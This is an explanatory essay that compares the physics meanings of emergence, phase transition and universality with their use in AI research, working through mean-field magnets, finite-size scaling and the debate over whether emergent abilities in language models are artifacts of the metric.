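# Emergence, phase transition and universality: how rigorous are physics terms in AI?

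## What emergence, phase transition and universality mean in physics

Emergence, phase transition and universality are terms from statistical physics, which explains the behaviour of matter by the joint behaviour of very many particles. AI researchers now say that a large language model has "an emergent ability" when smaller models lack it, that a neural network goes through "a phase transition in training" when its performance changes within a short stretch of training steps, and that separately trained networks learn "universal features" when they develop the same internal detectors or circuits. Some researchers are careful with these terms. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) put "phase transition" in quotation marks when they first apply it to neural networks, though they use no quotation marks when they write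 about the models' emergent capabilities.

A physicist who claims a phase transition in a magnet or a fluid needs to identify the quantity the experimenter varied and a second quantity that tells the two phases apart, and to show what happens to the change as the system grows. To call behavior universal, a physicist needs measured numbers that agree across systems with different constituents. "Emergent" is the loosest of the three terms. Physicists mostly use it to mean that a whole has a property its parts lack, and the property need not appear suddenly.

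### Phases and the kinds of transition

The standard example of a phase transition is a ferromagnet. Its atoms act as small magnets, called spins. At high temperature the spins point in all directions and cancel out. Below a critical temperature they line up, giving the material a magnetization even without an outside field. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity the experimenter varies. Magnetization is the order parameter, a measured quantity that takes distinct values in the two phases. It is zero above the critical temperature and nonzero below it. As Kadanoff (2009) points out in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, each transition has its own order parameter, and finding it can take years of work. The order parameter is the density for liquid and vapour and a quantum wave function for a superfluid.

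In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps, and the two phases can exist side by side. When water boils at ordinary pressure, for example, its density drops by a factor of roughly 1,600, and the kettle holds liquid and steam at the same temperature. In a continuous transition, the order parameter changes without a jump, while its fluctuations grow without bound, as in the magnet at its critical temperature in zero field. The same magnet also has a first-order transition below the critical temperature. If an outside field changes slowly from "down" to "up", the magnetization reverses all at once as the field passes zero. This jump shrinks as the temperature rises and disappears at the critical point.

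A crossover can look as steep as either of these, but it stays smooth however large the system becomes. Spins that do not interact with each other are an example. In a magnetic field of strength h, measured relative to the temperature, the average value of one spin is tanh h, an S-shaped curve running from −1 (down) to +1 (up). As the spins cool, the flip from down to up happens over a narrower range of the actual field. But at any given temperature, the curve is the same for a billion spins as for one.

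### The mean-field magnet

Let the spins interact, and there is a simple calculation that produces a true critical point. Each spin feels its neighbours, whose directions fluctuate. The physicist Pierre Weiss replaced those fluctuating neighbours by their average, m, so that every spin sits in an effective field proportional to m. With no outside field, the formula for a single spin then becomes

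m = tanh(m/t),

where t is the temperature divided by the critical temperature. The unknown stands on both sides because the spins produce the very field that aligns them.

The solutions are the points where the straight line m meets the curve tanh(m/t), whose slope at the origin is 1/t. The two always meet at m = 0. If t is above 1, the curve starts out shallower than the line and bends further away from it, so there are no other solutions. If t is below 1, the curve starts out steeper and then flattens, so it crosses the line at two more points, +m and −m. A system at fixed temperature minimizes its free energy, which is lower at these two points than at zero, so the magnet ends up at one of them.

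Close to t = 1 the magnetization is small, and tanh x is nearly x − x³/3. The equation becomes m = m/t − m³/(3t³). Dividing by m and rearranging gives m² = 3t²(1 − t), and since t² is almost 1,

m ≈ √(3(1 − t)).

At t = 0.99 this gives m ≈ 0.17, so a magnet one per cent below its critical temperature already has about a sixth of its full alignment. At t = 0.9999 it gives m ≈ 0.017. A critical exponent is the power with which a quantity vanishes or diverges near the critical point. Here the exponent, written β, is 1/2, so coming a hundred times closer to the critical point shrinks the magnetization tenfold.

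The curve is continuous but has a singularity at t = 1. It is zero on the warm side and rises from zero with infinite slope on the cold side. An S-shaped curve of the kind fitted to a steep rise in test accuracy has no singularity, however steep it is.

### Why a finite system has no true transition

Physicists define a phase transition as a singularity of the free energy, which a finite system at nonzero temperature cannot have. In statistical mechanics, the probability of each arrangement of a system's spins is proportional to exp(−E/T), where E is the arrangement's energy and T is the temperature. The free energy comes from the logarithm of the sum of these exponentials over all arrangements. With N spins, the sum has 2^N terms, all smooth and positive, so the sum and its logarithm are smooth too. Only a sum with infinitely many terms can have a kink or a jump, so the transition of a many-body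 system at nonzero temperature becomes a true singularity only in the thermodynamic limit, where the system size is infinite. The argument fails at absolute zero because E/T is then infinite.

In *Theories of Matter*, Kadanoff (2010) recounts a 1937 meeting in Amsterdam where Hendrik Kramers observed that a sharp transition needs an infinite system. The audience could not agree whether statistical mechanics could account for the liquid state, so Kramers held a vote, which reportedly tied. Mean-field theory was part of the trouble. Weiss's equation contains no N, and it predicts a transition even for two spins joined by one bond, which the argument about finite sums rules out. Kadanoff calls this a "grave failure" of the theory.

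The water in a kettle is also finite. Its finite size smooths the transition, but it has so many molecules that the smoothing is far too small to observe. A phase transition in the strict sense is an extrapolation from how large systems behave. The finite size of neural networks is therefore a poor objection to talk of phase transitions in AI, because it would also rule out boiling. The relevant test is whether the change gets sharper as the system grows, and how it does so.

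### Detecting a transition in finite data

Finite-size scaling is the study of how a transition changes with the size of the sample. Near a continuous transition, fluctuations in different parts of a material are correlated over a distance called the correlation length, which diverges at the critical point with an exponent ν. In a sample of width L, the correlation length cannot exceed L, so the sample stops behaving like an infinite system once the correlation length reaches L. The region over which the transition is rounded therefore shrinks as L^(−1/ν). In the two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of up-or-down spins that interact with their nearest neighbours, ν is 1, so doubling the width of the grid halves the rounded region.

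In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply these methods to grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. They describe the methods as a sequence of dependent steps, any of which can fail. The first is to choose an order parameter and a size variable that enlarges systems within a single family without changing what kind of system they are. Measurements at several sizes are meaningful only once both are chosen. They argue that a steep curve at one size does not yet amount to a falsifiable claim.

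The next link uses a quantity that the physicist Kurt Binder introduced. The Binder cumulant compares two averages of the order parameter over many samples:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²).

In the disordered phase of a large magnet, m scatters around zero in a bell curve, for which ⟨m⁴⟩ equals 3⟨m²⟩², so U is zero. In the ordered phase, m sits close to one of two opposite values, so ⟨m⁴⟩ equals ⟨m²⟩² and U is 2/3. As the system grows, U gets closer to zero in the disordered phase and to 2/3 in the ordered phase. At the critical point U hardly depends on size, so the curves of U for different sizes cross there. The experimenter can find the critical point from this crossing without knowing any exponent.

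| What to measure as the system grows | Continuous transition | First-order transition | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the change | Shrinks as a power of size that ν sets | Shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of parts | Stops shrinking |
| Peak of the fluctuations (susceptibility) | Grows as a power that the critical exponents set | Grows in proportion to the number of parts | Levels off |
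| Binder cumulant | Curves cross near one point | Often dips below zero near the transition | No crossing that holds across sizes |
| Spread of the order parameter at the transition | No gap between phases that survives growth | Two peaks that stay apart | One peak |

Hysteresis helps identify first-order transitions. Where two phases can coexist, each can persist past the point at which the other becomes the stable one, as pure water can stay liquid some way below freezing. If an experimenter slowly raises the control parameter through the transition and then lowers it again, the order parameter therefore jumps at a higher control value on the way up than on the way down. But any sluggish system, such as a glass, also lags behind its controls and traces a loop. The experimenter therefore has to repeat the sweep at slower and slower speeds. If the loop closes as the sweep slows, it was caused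 only by lag.

None of these tests is reliable over a narrow range of sizes. A crossover with a long but finite correlation length looks like a transition until the samples are larger than that length, and a first-order transition with a small jump can look like a continuous one.

### Universality and the renormalization group

Weiss's exponent of 1/2 is wrong for most real materials. In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim compared data on seven fluids near the critical point, the temperature and pressure at which the difference between liquid and vapour disappears. Kadanoff reports that the density difference between the two vanished with an exponent of about 1/3. Three-dimensional magnets whose spins can point only in two opposite directions have the same exponents as the fluids. This seems surprising, because the fluids consist of moving molecules that attract each other, while the magnets' spins are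 fixed in place in a crystal.

Physicists say that the two belong to the same universality class, which is a set of systems that differ in microscopic detail but share critical exponents and scaling functions. Scaling functions are the curves onto which data fall when properly rescaled. Magnets whose spins can turn freely within a plane have different exponents, which they share with superfluids. The Ising model on a two-dimensional grid has β = 1/8. In the usual materials, where forces are short-range, the class depends on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter, and hardly at all on the chemistry.

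Renormalization group theory explains this. Kadanoff illustrates it with a grid of 81 spins. He divides the grid into nine blocks of nine and replaces each block with one spin that points the way most of its members point. This is coarse-graining, which replaces many microscopic variables with a few that suffice to predict the system's behaviour. The new grid has nine spins at three times the old spacing. Near the critical point, the interactions that would make these nine spins behave as the blocks did have the same form as the original interactions, but different strengths. The procedure is then repeated on the new grid.

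Each round multiplies every strength s (or a suitable combination of strengths) by a fixed factor, s′ = 3^y s. If y is negative, the strength shrinks toward zero, and physicists call it irrelevant. At y = −1, for example, five rounds reduce it to 1/243 of its original value. If y is positive, the strength grows, and they call it relevant. The distance from the critical temperature is relevant, so one has to tune the temperature to reach the critical point. At the critical point, once the irrelevant strengths have gone, further blocking leaves the description unchanged, and physicists call this description a fixed point. Around 1970 Kenneth Wilson turned this picture into a method of calculation by following every possible kind of interaction at once.

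All systems whose descriptions end up at the same fixed point form one universality class. A fluid and a single-axis magnet differ only in irrelevant strengths. The exponents come from the growth rates at the fixed point. For example, each round divides the correlation length, counted in grid spacings, by 3 and multiplies the distance from the critical temperature by 3^y. These two changes are consistent only if the correlation length diverges with exponent ν = 1/y.

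A single matching exponent is weak evidence that two systems share a universality class, especially if the exponent is 1/2, because almost any smooth equation in which a symmetric state splits into two yields a square root. A good fit at large scale is also weak evidence about the underlying mechanism, because blocking discards the details. McKenzie's *Emergence* (2025) gives the example of water, whose phase diagram physicists can reproduce with a model that treats each molecule as a rigid body with a few point charges. It also lists looser senses of universality that physicists use, such as many different systems showing the same phenomenon, which involves no exponents.

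### "More Is Different"

Emergence has no comparable definition, and the text that most physicists cite for it is an essay. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that we could therefore reconstruct the world from them. He argued this by comparing molecules of increasing size. Ammonia is a pyramid, and the nitrogen atom at its tip tunnels through to the other side some thirty billion times a second, so on average the molecule is as symmetrical as the laws that govern it. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Nobody has observed phosphorus trifluoride inverting at a measurable rate, and a sugar molecule of about forty atoms stays left- or right-handed permanently. In a large crystal, the asymmetric state would last longer than the universe. Physicists call it broken symmetry when an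 object lacks the symmetry of the laws that govern it, and Anderson held that this becomes exact only in the limit of infinitely many particles. He concluded that each level of complexity requires new concepts, and that the research that finds them is as fundamental as any other.

McKenzie defines emergence by novelty alone. A property is emergent if the whole has it and the individual parts do not. He says that jumps, universality and unpredictability often accompany emergence, but that nobody has shown them to be necessary or sufficient for it. Water's density jumps when it boils, but water can also go from liquid to vapour around the critical point without a jump, so he considers the difference between liquid and vapour one of degree. Conversely, glasses acquire new properties through a smooth crossover.

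### Literal, model-based and figurative use

A borrowed term can be used in three ways. In literal use, the system meets the term's definition. Boiling water does if we accept the extrapolation to infinite size, and a proof or scaling data like those in the table above would show that a neural network does too. In model-based use, a solvable idealization meets the definition and the real system resembles it to some degree. Weiss's model of a magnet is an example. It correctly predicts that three-dimensional magnets have a critical point but gets the exponent wrong. It also predicts an ordered phase above absolute zero in a one-dimensional chain of spins, which has none. A model-based claim can therefore be wrong about the numbers or about whether a transition exists at all, so it has to be checked against the real system.

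Figurative use of a term rests on resemblance alone, but it can still be useful. Anderson remarked that particle physicists had borrowed "broken symmetry" strictly as an analogy, "whether a deep or a specious one remaining to be understood". The analogy turned out to be deep, and physicists now use broken symmetry to explain the masses of the W and Z particles.

Arnold and colleagues use "phase transition" figuratively, and they state that they mean it more broadly than physics does, as a sudden shift in a system's qualitative behaviour as some control parameter varies. When they ask language models whether a given integer is larger than 42, the answers of one chat-tuned model change abruptly at 42. In another test, with a bare integer as the prompt, the outputs of the Pythia models shift between 2020 and 2021. They think the likely cause is that the tokenizer, which cuts text into units,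 encodes numbers just below 2021 as one unit and those from 2021 on as two. Both shifts are transitions under their definition but not in the physicist's sense, because nothing in either test grows towards a limit.

Figurative use of a physics term causes trouble when it is undeclared, because the reader supplies the missing physics. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, described the same fault in the programs of his day and called it "wishful mnemonics". He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is begging the question, and may mislead himself most of all (quoted in *wishful mnemonics*, 2023, via the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell). His remedy was to rename the loop G0034 and see whether anyone still believed that it understood. The same test can be applied to the sentence "the network undergoes a phase transition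 at step 4,000". If G0034 replaces "phase transition", all that remains is a curve that is steep near step 4,000. Evidence for anything more has to come from the paper's measurements.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, apply the complaint to modern machine learning and distinguish two versions of it. A suggestive definition gives a new technique a name with everyday connotations, such as "curiosity", and so implies them without argument. An overloaded term already has an exact meaning that the new use contradicts. Their example is "deconvolution", which in mathematics reverses a convolution but in deep learning came to mean a different operation. "Phase transition" and "universality" are at risk of overloading. "Emergent" is open to both faults, because in ordinary speech it also suggests something that appeared unexpectedly. Once such a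 term is established, they note, later authors must either adopt it or replace it, and either choice confuses readers.

Lipton and Steinhardt do not want to ban analogies, which they think can be fruitful when authors qualify them, and they list their own papers among the offenders. One of their examples involves statistical physics. A well-known paper on why neural networks are hard to train cites a physics result on random landscapes as showing that, in high dimensions, all local minima probably have an error very close to that of the global minimum. Lipton and Steinhardt could not tell exactly what this claim meant. They thought it most likely meant that the gap in error is small for typical settings, which is partly a numerical observation, rather than that the gap vanishes as the dimension grows, which would be a statement about a limit.

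## Emergence as a new level of description and emergence as a sudden ability

AI researchers usually take their definition of an emergent ability from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). In it, Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of test score against model size, the score stays near random guessing up to some threshold and then climbs well above it. On one set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models score close to zero until they reach 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Google's LaMDA models do so until they reach 68 billion.

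Complexity scientists, who study systems of many interacting parts, use an older definition, by which a property is emergent when a coarse-grained description predicts the system and makes the microscopic detail unnecessary. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the example of a fluid. Following water molecule by molecule requires the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics predicts the flow from a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure.

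Nothing in the fluid example has to happen suddenly. Averages over more molecules fluctuate less, so the bulk description improves smoothly with size, and a fluid does not begin at any particular number of molecules. Because three molecules are not a fluid but a litre of them is, fluidity fits the literal wording of Wei and colleagues' definition, though it lacks the threshold and surprise they associate with emergence.

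Conversely, a program may do nothing useful until its programmer adds the final control loop. It might fail every test at line 999 and pass them all at line 1,000. Krakauer and colleagues deny that the ability's sudden appearance makes it emergent. The finished program may well have a compact description, such as "it sorts lists", but the jump is not evidence of one, because the last line did not reorganize the other 999.

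The two definitions also differ in what they compare. Physicists compare a whole with its parts, whereas Wei and colleagues compare separate models of different sizes, such as one with 6 billion parameters and one with 175 billion.

### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers classify emergence by whether one could deduce the behaviour of the whole from the parts. David Chalmers, whom McKenzie quotes, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced from the lower level even in principle, and weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected given the lower-level principles. In 1997, Mark Bedau defined weak emergence more exactly as "underivability except by simulation". His standard example is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update by a simple rule. The only way to learn its state after a million steps may be to run them all.

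Havlík (2025) suggests in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that neural networks resemble Bedau's automata, because the only way to find out which abilities a training run will produce is to carry it out. This does not require strong emergence, since a computer calculates a language model's output from its weights by arithmetic.

Bedau's sense of emergence differs from that of Krakauer and colleagues, and the two can classify the same case in opposite ways. The pressure of a dilute gas follows from a short calculation with averages, without any simulation, so it is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. Yet it is a textbook example of a coarse-grained description that works.

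### The case against output curves

Krakauer and colleagues begin from a minimum requirement, which is that any claim of emergence must identify a coarse-graining that still predicts the system. They then list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

1. Scaling: as generic components are added, a new internal organization arises that allows a simpler description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and the new organization allows a new description.
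3. Compression: the system holds compressed representations and exploits them to work more accurately or more efficiently.
4. Novel bases: the system finds a set of elements, an internal "alphabet", in which it encodes regularities.
5. Generalization: what an adaptive system acquired for one task also serves it in different tasks.

An abrupt change can therefore count towards emergence, but only if a new description comes with it.

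Krakauer and colleagues distinguish systems by where their order comes from. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as gases and crystals, complex structure arises from large numbers of nearly identical components following simple rules. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, much of the structure comes from a complex environment, and adaptation adjusts the components one by one. Training might therefore have built a regularity in a network's behaviour weight by weight, whereas a regularity in a gas cannot have been built molecule by molecule. They conclude that external behaviour cannot establish emergence in a knowledge-in system, and that researchers have to look inside it for the coarse-grained mechanism.

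Krakauer and colleagues consider a much-cited result on three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters gets 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion gets 8%, and one with 175 billion gets 80%. They take these figures from a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), which credits them to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They do not think such a jump shows that the network has entered a new phase. Some jumps look gradual under a different metric, and even a real one need not mean that the network has reorganized internally. Addition is a function, neural networks can approximate practically any function, and training on enough text may simply have "programmed" this one in.

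The numbers also fit poorly with the definition they are supposed to illustrate. A blind guess at the sum of two three-digit numbers is right about once in a thousand tries. If the 1% figure is correct, even the smallest of the three models does better than chance, and Wei and colleagues say the ability emerges at 13 billion parameters, before most of the rise. Three data points cannot show how accuracy changes between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

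Krakauer and colleagues also see no evidence of emergence in double descent, where a model's test error falls, rises and falls again as the model grows, because ordinary linear and polynomial regression can show the same pattern. They find unpublished work by Florentin Guth and Brice Ménard more persuasive. In a convolutional network, a type used mainly for images, the error peaked when the statistics of the learned features changed from an exponential to a scale-free spectrum. Krakauer and colleagues accept this as an emergent capability because the change in performance came with a change in internal structure.

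OthelloGPT comes close to emergence as a new level of description, and it involves no sudden jump in ability with size. It is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, although the training data never showed the board. A board position is a good coarse-graining of a game because it sums up everything in the move history that determines which moves are legal.

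Other researchers examined the network and concluded that it had learned a "bag of heuristics". On this reading, a great many separate rules, each useful in some positions, together produce the internal board, so it is much less compact than it first appeared. Krakauer and colleagues add that there is only weak evidence that the board representation causes the network's predictions, and they leave the case open. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the same representation as "causally relevant" a few sentences earlier. The network's makers had also reported that editing the internal board changed the predicted moves. The dispute over compactness seems more serious, because a mechanism can be causal and still involve too many rules to serve as a simpler description.

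Krakauer and colleagues distinguish all of this from emergent intelligence, by which they mean solving a broad range of problems with a few coarse-grained ideas, adapted by analogy. Their example is the inverse-square law, which applies to gravity, electrostatics and acoustics. A calculator has many capabilities but cannot transfer ideas between them. They judged in 2025 that language models had shown emergent capability at best.

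### Does training towards a target rule out emergence?

Some of what Krakauer and colleagues write suggests that a property isn't emergent if it was a target of design, learning or selection. They stress that quartz was never designed, trained or selected to produce a voltage under pressure. They also say we would hardly describe a network's property as emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it in.

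Applied generally, this rule would exclude much of biology, including their own examples. Their table of emergence in knowledge-in systems lists bird flocks and the chemical trails by which insects divide up their work, and natural selection presumably favoured both. It also lists the centre-surround filters of the visual system, which respond to a spot that contrasts with its surroundings. They attribute these filters to cells maximizing the information they share, which is a very clear training target. Krakauer and colleagues say elsewhere that knowledge-in systems can be emergent, so they cannot mean the rule strictly.

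Training rewards a language model for predicting the next piece of text, but it does not specify a method for carrying digits or a representation of an Othello board. If a compact mechanism forms because it improves prediction, it can still count as emergent under the coarse-graining definition.

A system whose components are individually adjusted can also be described at a new level. John Hopfield's 1982 network, also in the table, stores memories by adjusting the connections between its neurons. According to McKenzie, a phase diagram for the network shows that reliable recall depends on the level of noise and the number of memories per neuron, and breaks down above about 0.14 memories per neuron. We can therefore use a few numbers to predict whether the network remembers, without knowing each connection.

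Behaviour is weaker evidence in a trained system than in a gas, but it should not be ruled out. Physicists worked out thermodynamics from bulk measurements before they understood atoms. A few variables that predicted the scores of language models across sizes and training sets would also be a coarse-grained description, even if they were found without examining the inside of a network. A plot of accuracy against size falls short of this when it gives no way to predict the next jump, a limitation that Wei and colleagues stress.

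Krakauer and colleagues also switch between two kinds of coarse-graining without saying so. Fluid dynamics is physicists' description of water, whereas the board in OthelloGPT is a description of the game encoded in the network. That internal board also describes the network only if someone who knew it could predict the network's moves without consulting the weights.

Berti and colleagues have turned this into a usable test. After Krakauer and colleagues criticized their survey for neglecting effective theories, they adopted the critics' criterion in a revised version, where they consider an abrupt curve neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. The test is whether a simple circuit tracks the ability, whether intervening on the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit is enough to predict the behaviour without the weights. According to the survey, most of the 137 emergent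 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested this way.

### Is the machine-learning sense illegitimate?

Krakauer and colleagues concede that emergence has no single accepted definition, so Wei and colleagues cannot have violated one. Wei and colleagues also said they were choosing a narrow meaning for a word with many informal ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls the language-model sense "related—but distinct" from the one in complexity science. It reports that confusion over the term has hampered discussions among journalists, researchers and members of Congress.

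A field can define its terms as it likes, as long as nobody draws conclusions from the other meaning. A reader who learns that addition is "emergent" in a language model may infer that the network has reorganized itself, which Wei and colleagues' definition does not imply. They make this mistake easier by tracing their definition to Anderson's essay.

Their definition also has problems. Havlík finds it too phenomenological, meaning that it describes how graphs look and ignores what happens inside the network. He imagines a world in which people only ever used very large models. With no small models for comparison, nobody could call any ability emergent in this sense, though the abilities would still arise and have causes.

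Wei and colleagues report 14 tasks on which LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion perform near chance, while PaLM does better than chance with only 62 billion. They suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may explain this, and say that the scale at which an ability appears is not a fixed property of the ability. An ability is therefore "emergent" in their sense only relative to a particular set of models.

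### What Wei and colleagues measured

McKenzie claims much more for the paper. He writes that ChatGPT's arrival made it seem as if the field had undergone a "phase transition", that this is more than a metaphor, and that Wei and colleagues made it "concrete and rigorous".

Wei and colleagues use the term "phase transition" for a dramatic change in overall behaviour that one would not have foreseen from smaller systems, and they cite a 1987 paper by Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), that paper covered sharp thresholds in symbolic search and constraint-satisfaction programs as control parameters vary. Wei and colleagues' explanation mentions no control parameter, and it makes a phase transition depend on what an observer could have foreseen, which is not part of the physical definition.

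Their evidence comes from results in earlier papers, some of them their own. They plotted task scores against training computation, with one point for each model, and did not propose an order parameter or estimate an exponent. Because model size rises with computation in most of these families, it has to serve as both the control parameter and the system size. Testing whether a change sharpens with size requires varying something else, such as the amount of training data, at several fixed sizes and comparing the curves. Many of the model families used the same number of training examples at every size, so the published results allowed few such comparisons.

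Krakauer and colleagues add that temperature is a single number, whereas "scale" combines large amounts of interdependent text and parameters. Wei and colleagues similarly advise treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables.

McKenzie also discusses the thermodynamic limit and the care needed with finite data, and he notes that researchers are struggling to agree on metrics that show clear jumps in language models. In condensed matter physics, he adds, identifying the right order parameter has sometimes earned a Nobel Prize. By these standards, Wei and colleagues used "phase transition" figuratively.

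## The objection that emergent abilities are artifacts of the metric

A test score can jump because of how researchers compute it, without any jump in the model itself. Wei and colleagues themselves noted that exact string match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right, may make many small improvements look like emergence. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, expressed this idea as a formula and tested it. They question both the suddenness and the unpredictability of emergent abilities.

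### How steady improvement can look like a jump

A language model produces text one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every candidate. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct one. The average loss over large amounts of text falls smoothly as models grow, roughly as a power of the number of parameters N. Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that the loss on the tokens of a particular task behaves in the same way:

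−ln p = (N/c)^α, so p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

where c is a positive constant and α is negative.

Now take an answer that is L tokens long, and suppose the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For L = 5 the numbers are:

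| Chance of getting one token right (p) | Expected wrong tokens out of 5 | Chance of an exact match (p⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.5 | 0.002 |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.77 |

On a five-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.3 to 0.5 removes an average of one error but raises exact match by only about three percentage points. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 removes fewer errors, an average of 0.75 per answer, but raises exact match by about 45 points.

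Small tests exaggerate the effect. At p = 0.3 the model gets about one answer in 400 completely right, so on a test of 100 questions it scores zero with probability (1 − 0.00243)^100, or about 78%. A researcher would usually conclude that the model cannot do the task. On a test of 10,000 questions, it would get about 24 completely right.

On the usual graph, with model size on a logarithmic axis, requiring longer answers shifts the accuracy curve toward larger models without making it steeper. Raising p to the power L multiplies the loss by L, which under a power law has the same effect as shrinking the model. With α = −1/2, for example, a model of size N gets five tokens right as often as a model of size N/25 gets one right, so the five-token curve is the one-token curve shifted to models 25 times larger. This looks like a jump because the smaller models now fall on the flat lower part of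 the curve. If we count wrong tokens instead, the same models already show improvement with size.

By the physicist's tests this is a crossover, because the rise stays equally wide on that axis however long the answer gets. The same formula appears in physics in one-dimensional percolation, where p^L is the chance that a chain of L links holds if each link holds with probability p. The only critical point is at p = 1, which no model of finite size reaches under this formula.

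### The three tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested arithmetic on the four GPT-3 models then available from OpenAI, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores on four- and five-digit answers showed the familiar flat stretch followed by a steep rise. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the output. Under this measure, performance improved steadily with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

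The result on length is the most convincing of these because it tests the formula itself, not just whether a curve looks smooth. Four models are too few to establish that a curve is smooth, especially when the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

For other model families, they had to rely on published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. They used a score that compares the total rise in performance with the typical change between neighbouring model sizes, so it is high when most of the rise happens in one step. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Jason Wei, the lead author of the original paper, had also labelled emergent cases by hand, and over 92% of these used either exact string match or multiple choice grade. Multiple choice grade is 1 if the model puts the highest probability on the correct option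 and 0 otherwise.

The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use each metric. If most tasks use these two metrics, most emergent cases will involve them whatever the cause. Some of the 39 metrics are also very specialized, such as a score for gender bias, and probably had few chances to show a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues provide better evidence with a direct comparison. They took tasks on which the LaMDA models' scores jumped under multiple choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

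They also warn that chance alone could produce some sharp-looking curves, because BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They put the number at about a million, although their own figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to roughly 90,000, which is still a large number.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, an "ability" to reconstruct images appeared abruptly. They got a similar result with transformers that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if the network classified every image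 in a short sequence correctly.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out in a general definition that the same thing happens whenever a score records only whether some underlying quantity has passed a threshold. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) gives the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump rises gradually with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The image experiments prove that a metric can create such a jump, but not that it did so in any particular language model.

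Researchers also disagree about which metrics count as smooth. Wei and colleagues rescored three text-generation tasks with BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which all give partial credit, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues reply in an appendix that partial credit does not make a metric smooth. In their simulations, BLEU and a version of ROUGE also respond sharply to small changes in the error per token. This is a fair answer, because the simulations show how the metrics behave when the underlying improvement is smooth. But the metric explanation would be impossible to refute if its defenders could call a metric sharp merely because it showed a jump.

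### What a smooth curve leaves open

If rescoring produces a smooth curve, the steep exact-match curve is no longer evidence for a transition, because gradual improvement would produce it too. Schaeffer and colleagues claim little more than this. They write that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, and they explicitly deny having shown that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

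The way networks work can change with size even when the curve is smooth. As a magnet cools through its critical temperature, its magnetization starts to rise from zero, but its energy remains continuous. Someone who measured only the energy, at four widely spaced temperatures, would notice nothing unusual. Similarly, the larger models in a family might add numbers by carrying digits while the smaller ones rely on memorized sums, and the average number of wrong tokens could still fall steadily.

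The argument also depends on the loss improving smoothly on the task in question. Scaling laws describe an average over huge amounts of text, so a sudden improvement on three-digit sums would hardly move that average. Wei and colleagues checked LaMDA's loss on six emergent tasks. On all six, it improved over the range of model sizes where the ordinary scores were still near chance, which supports the metric explanation. On the three text-generation tasks, however, the loss curve also had an "elbow" at the size where the scores began to rise sharply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not those in which continuous measures jump as well.

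### Are token errors independent?

Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that token errors are not independent, as they assume, but defend the assumption by saying that the resulting curves resemble the published ones. The assumption matters more than this defense suggests. A model that answers half of all five-token problems perfectly and gets every token wrong on the rest averages 2.5 wrong tokens per problem, the same as a model that gets each token right independently with probability 0.5. But the first model's exact-match score is 50%, while the second's is about 3%.

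A family of models could therefore go from making errors scattered across many answers to getting each answer either entirely right or entirely wrong. Its exact-match score would jump while its average token error stayed the same, and the partial-credit metric would be the misleading one. The roughly geometric fall in GPT-3's arithmetic accuracy with length is evidence against this, but it remains possible for tasks where nobody has checked how accuracy depends on length.

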